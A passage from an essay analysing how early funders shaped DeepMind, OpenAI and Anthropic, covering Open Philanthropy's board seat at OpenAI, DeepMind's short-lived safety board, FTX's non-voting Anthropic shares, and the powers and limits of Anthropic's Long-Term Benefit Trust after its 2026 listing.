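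Whether another investor would have replaced a lab's backer and whether other labs would have replaced its work are connected questions, because when investors doubt an idea, rival labs usually doubt it too. Estimating the two separately and multiplying the results can therefore mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that the field believes in large language models. If it does, another investor would certainly have stepped in, and other labs would have done 90% of the work anyway. If it doesn't, the lab has a 40% chance of failing without its backer, and others would have done only half the work. On average, the lab's chance of failing without its backer, *p*, is 20%, and 30% of its work is irreplaceable. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 6% of its work, but the correct figure is 10%, because the backer matters only in the sceptical case, when the lab is also hardest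 to replace. DeepMind probably started in something close to the sceptical case, with few willing investors and few other groups attempting the same thing. By 2021 Anthropic had more possible investors and more rivals, so its backers probably had less effect on the speed of AI than its dependence on them would suggest.

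## Conditions attached to mission-driven money

An investor who did nothing to speed up a lab could still have changed how it worked by investing on terms that an ordinary investor would have refused. A funder can ask for such terms or let the founders set up the company as they like. At the three labs, the founders probably wanted most of the unusual terms more than their funders did.

| Lab | Term | Who wanted it | How long it lasted | Visible result |
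|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Board seat and shared oversight of safety work | Open Philanthropy, with OpenAI's encouragement | 2017 to 2021 | Little that outsiders can see |
| DeepMind | Independent safety board | The founders | One meeting | None known |
| Anthropic | No votes for FTX's shares | Probably the founders | Until FTX's estate sold them in 2024 | FTX's bankruptcy administrators had no votes |
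| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The founders | 2021 to the present | Directors may put the mission ahead of profit |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders | 2023 to the present | The trust chooses most directors |

### Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted Holden Karnofsky and one other director to jointly oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky expected to argue for alignment research, close study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Dustin Moskovitz pointed out that large early investors in start-ups often get board seats. A venture firm might therefore have asked for one too, but it would have been unlikely to ask to supervise the safety work.

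Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership every year and to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI was doing anything differently as a result. The closest public answer is Moskovitz's comment in 2023 that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. Moskovitz added that it is hard to show what any one director changes, and that he wasn't sure how much he could legally share. The case for the grant depended on influence, and his comment is weak evidence of it, although the public would rarely learn of a bad decision that a director prevented in private.

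Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. When someone asked him in 2022 about agreements that stop departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, he said he didn't know whether OpenAI used them. Critics have held this against him, since he had spent about four years on the board and could have asked.

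Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. If he did, the grant may have had its largest effect in November 2023, when four of the six directors, including Toner, voted to fire Sam Altman. Four votes were the smallest majority, so Altman would have kept his job without her vote.

Fortune (2026) reports that the directors removed Altman partly over safety concerns, and that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in and reinstated him within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. One critic of the grant later cited this as proof that it had bought little influence over how OpenAI was run. A defender answered that prediction markets had for a time indicated that Altman might stay out, so nobody could have known in 2017 that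 the board's power would fail.

The defender is right about what Open Philanthropy could have foreseen. But the episode shows that a majority of the board had less power than it appeared to have, because the staff could leave together and a rich company was ready to hire them. Another participant in the dispute thought the real mistake was letting the safety-minded directors lose their seats. By that person's count, these directors held about half the seats at the start of 2023 and none a year later.

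### What OpenAI may have received besides money

Some people thought $30 million was a low price for a seat on OpenAI's board. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman (not the OpenAI donor Reid Hoffman) took the low price as a bad sign. Open Philanthropy's grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced, so he reasoned that OpenAI must want something other than cash, and he thought it wanted Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he expected people new to the subject to read it as an endorsement.

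Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need anyone's approval. One added that $1 billion pledged was not $1 billion in the bank, which tax filings later confirmed. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to want the money, which removes Hoffman's main ground for suspecting hidden terms.

Hoffman had an answer to this as well. If the grant was large by OpenAI's standards, it helped expand a lab that he believed was making AI more dangerous. So the seat had a downside whether or not the money mattered to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy needed Karnofsky's influence to outweigh it. The commenters gave good reasons to doubt Hoffman's account of OpenAI's motives, but they were writing only weeks after the grant and couldn't show what that influence had achieved.

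### DeepMind's safety board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they demanded that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general AI they built. Google agreed. The board met only once, in 2015, according to the history by Metz and colleagues. Elon Musk took part in that meeting, months before he helped to start OpenAI.

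The founders then spent years seeking more independence. Metz and colleagues report that the founders tried to break away in 2017, and that Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff. Talks with Google ended in 2021 without the separate legal structure the founders had wanted, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab.

Jaan Tallinn was on DeepMind's board before the sale and shared the founders' worries, but he owned only about 1% of the company. The founders' bargaining power came from Facebook's rival offer and Google's eagerness to buy. Google's acceptance of the safety condition is evidence against the idea that only mission-driven funders will accept one. The case also shows that such conditions can be hard to enforce, because the founders had sold all their shares and could do little to hold Google to its promise except threaten to leave.

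A condition of sale can have more force than this. When the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's sold itself to Unilever in 2000, it kept an independent board with real powers. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and Fortune reports that seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension holdings. A critic named Fried complained to Fortune that the board could do whatever it wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove its members. DeepMind's founders would have needed a board like that. Even so, Unilever got round Ben & Jerry's decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

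### Anthropic's investors without votes

A venture firm that provides most of the money in a funding round usually expects voting rights and often a board seat. FTX provided 86% of Anthropic's Series B and got neither. When FTX collapsed, its administrators took over its stake of roughly an eighth of Anthropic but gained no power over the company.

Tallinn and Moskovitz had a little more access as board observers, who can attend meetings and speak but cannot vote or otherwise stop a decision. Tallinn had turned down a board seat, and the observer role fitted his aim of having a voice in AI companies.

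Anthropic's policy on releasing new models shows what investors give up when they rely on access. According to one critic of the company, Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh both left talks with its leaders believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced that frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

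The investors may have misunderstood, or Dario Amodei may have changed his mind. Either way, the investors had no contract to enforce. FTX seems to have paid Anthropic a generous price, but it apparently asked for no change of conduct in return, unlike the responsible fund in Oehmke and Opp's model.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The priority safety gets therefore depends largely on who chooses the directors.

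Anthropic gave much of the power to choose its directors to a trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. When the Series C closed in 2023, Anthropic changed its charter and gave the trust a special class of shares. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and later three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. According to Anthropic's announcement, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

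That majority soon became an even split, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. In early October, the trust controlled four of the seven seats but had not replaced a director who resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties, so those three could have outvoted the trust's directors.

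According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the trust can currently elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has no vote on other shareholder matters and no right to profits. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. The company has to tell the trust in advance about some major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and its directors could then try to stop them.

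The listing also gave the seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share lapses once the group holding it has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

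### What later investors accepted

If only mission-driven investors would tolerate such limits, other investors should have refused them. Most did not.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, as FTX did. Amazon and Google had their own reasons to accept this, since regulators look harder at deals that give a large company control of a smaller one. Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock around the time of the listing, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Public shareholders can vote, but Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

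Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's legal duty to the public could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Anthropic still expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it. Perhaps it could have raised more without that duty, but the duty clearly didn't deter buyers.

Investors often accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because the companies that investors most want can insist on such terms. But founders usually own a lot of stock and gain when its price rises. Anthropic's trustees don't,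 so investors concede more by giving them control of most of the board.

Spark Capital is therefore the most useful case, because it is an ordinary venture firm and it led the round at which Anthropic created the trust. It also got some influence in return. Razavi sits on the board as the investors' director, and loops reports that earlier versions of the charter required either her approval or that of 61% of the directors for certain decisions. Even with every seat filled, the trust's directors would have been three of five (60%) or four of seven (57%), so they could not have taken those decisions without Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

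Conventional investors have accepted similar limits elsewhere. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, a non-profit board controlled the company and capped its investors' returns. Inflection, which Greylock helped fund, was a public benefit corporation. With venture funding, Anthropic could probably still have been one from the start, and it might have had a trust too.

### Did early investors make the trust easier to create?

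Defenders of the early investors can make the narrower claim that patient money at the start may have let Anthropic's founders settle how the company would work before anyone else had the power to object. A company usually needs its existing investors' consent to change its charter in ways that affect them, so it matters who held the votes just before the Series C.

At the prices in Notice.co's records, the Series A investors bought about 48 million shares, FTX 44.5 million, and the other Series B investors about 7 million. If all these shares had carried equal votes, FTX would have had about 45% of the investors' votes, enough to block any change that needed two thirds of them. Because FTX's shares had no votes, the Series A investors had about 87% of the investors' votes, assuming everyone else's shares carried votes.

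By the spring of 2023 FTX's administrators were recovering money for its creditors, and they would have found it awkward to approve a trust designed to restrain the pursuit of profit. An ordinary venture firm in FTX's place would have had similar doubts. FTX's lack of votes may therefore have made a real difference, although Spark's consent shows that a profit-seeking investor could be persuaded.

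If venture firms had funded the first two rounds, there is perhaps an even chance that Anthropic would still have created a trust with the power to choose most of the board. The founders would have wanted one just as much, but they would have had to persuade investors to give up votes. This estimate rests mainly on Spark's example, but Spark invested after ChatGPT had strengthened Anthropic's position.

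### Whether the trust would hold

The most direct criticism of the trust is that shareholders can get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. John Morley, a law professor who wrote about the trust's design, called this a "failsafe" that protects shareholders. loops found nothing in the charter that lets shareholders override the trust and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust's terms were still undisclosed in late October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article.

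The founders' new share changes who is most likely to overrule the trustees. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule them if the employees agree. A hostile investor now has much less chance of removing the trust, but the trust is also a weaker check on the founders. It would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

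Critics also doubt that the trustees would use their power to slow the company down. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. However, the physicist has advised the government on national security, and people used to judging large risks may be harder to pressure than specialists whose careers depend on the AI industry. The trust's public actions so far have mostly been appointments, which are too little evidence to settle the question.

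An investor can also exert pressure without any votes. When Anthropic considered taking money from the Gulf states, Dario Amodei told his staff that the hope of future investment could give such backers "some soft power". He thought the company should see how much it could raise without agreeing to their wishes and then hold firm. That may work while many investors are competing to invest, as they were in 2026, but it would be much harder for a company running out of cash.

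Suppliers have even more direct influence. Zinner reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay for the equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing. Google supplies chips, holds shares and still offers Anthropic up to $10 billion in financing. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for safety reasons, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power it had ordered, regardless of its share classes or charter.
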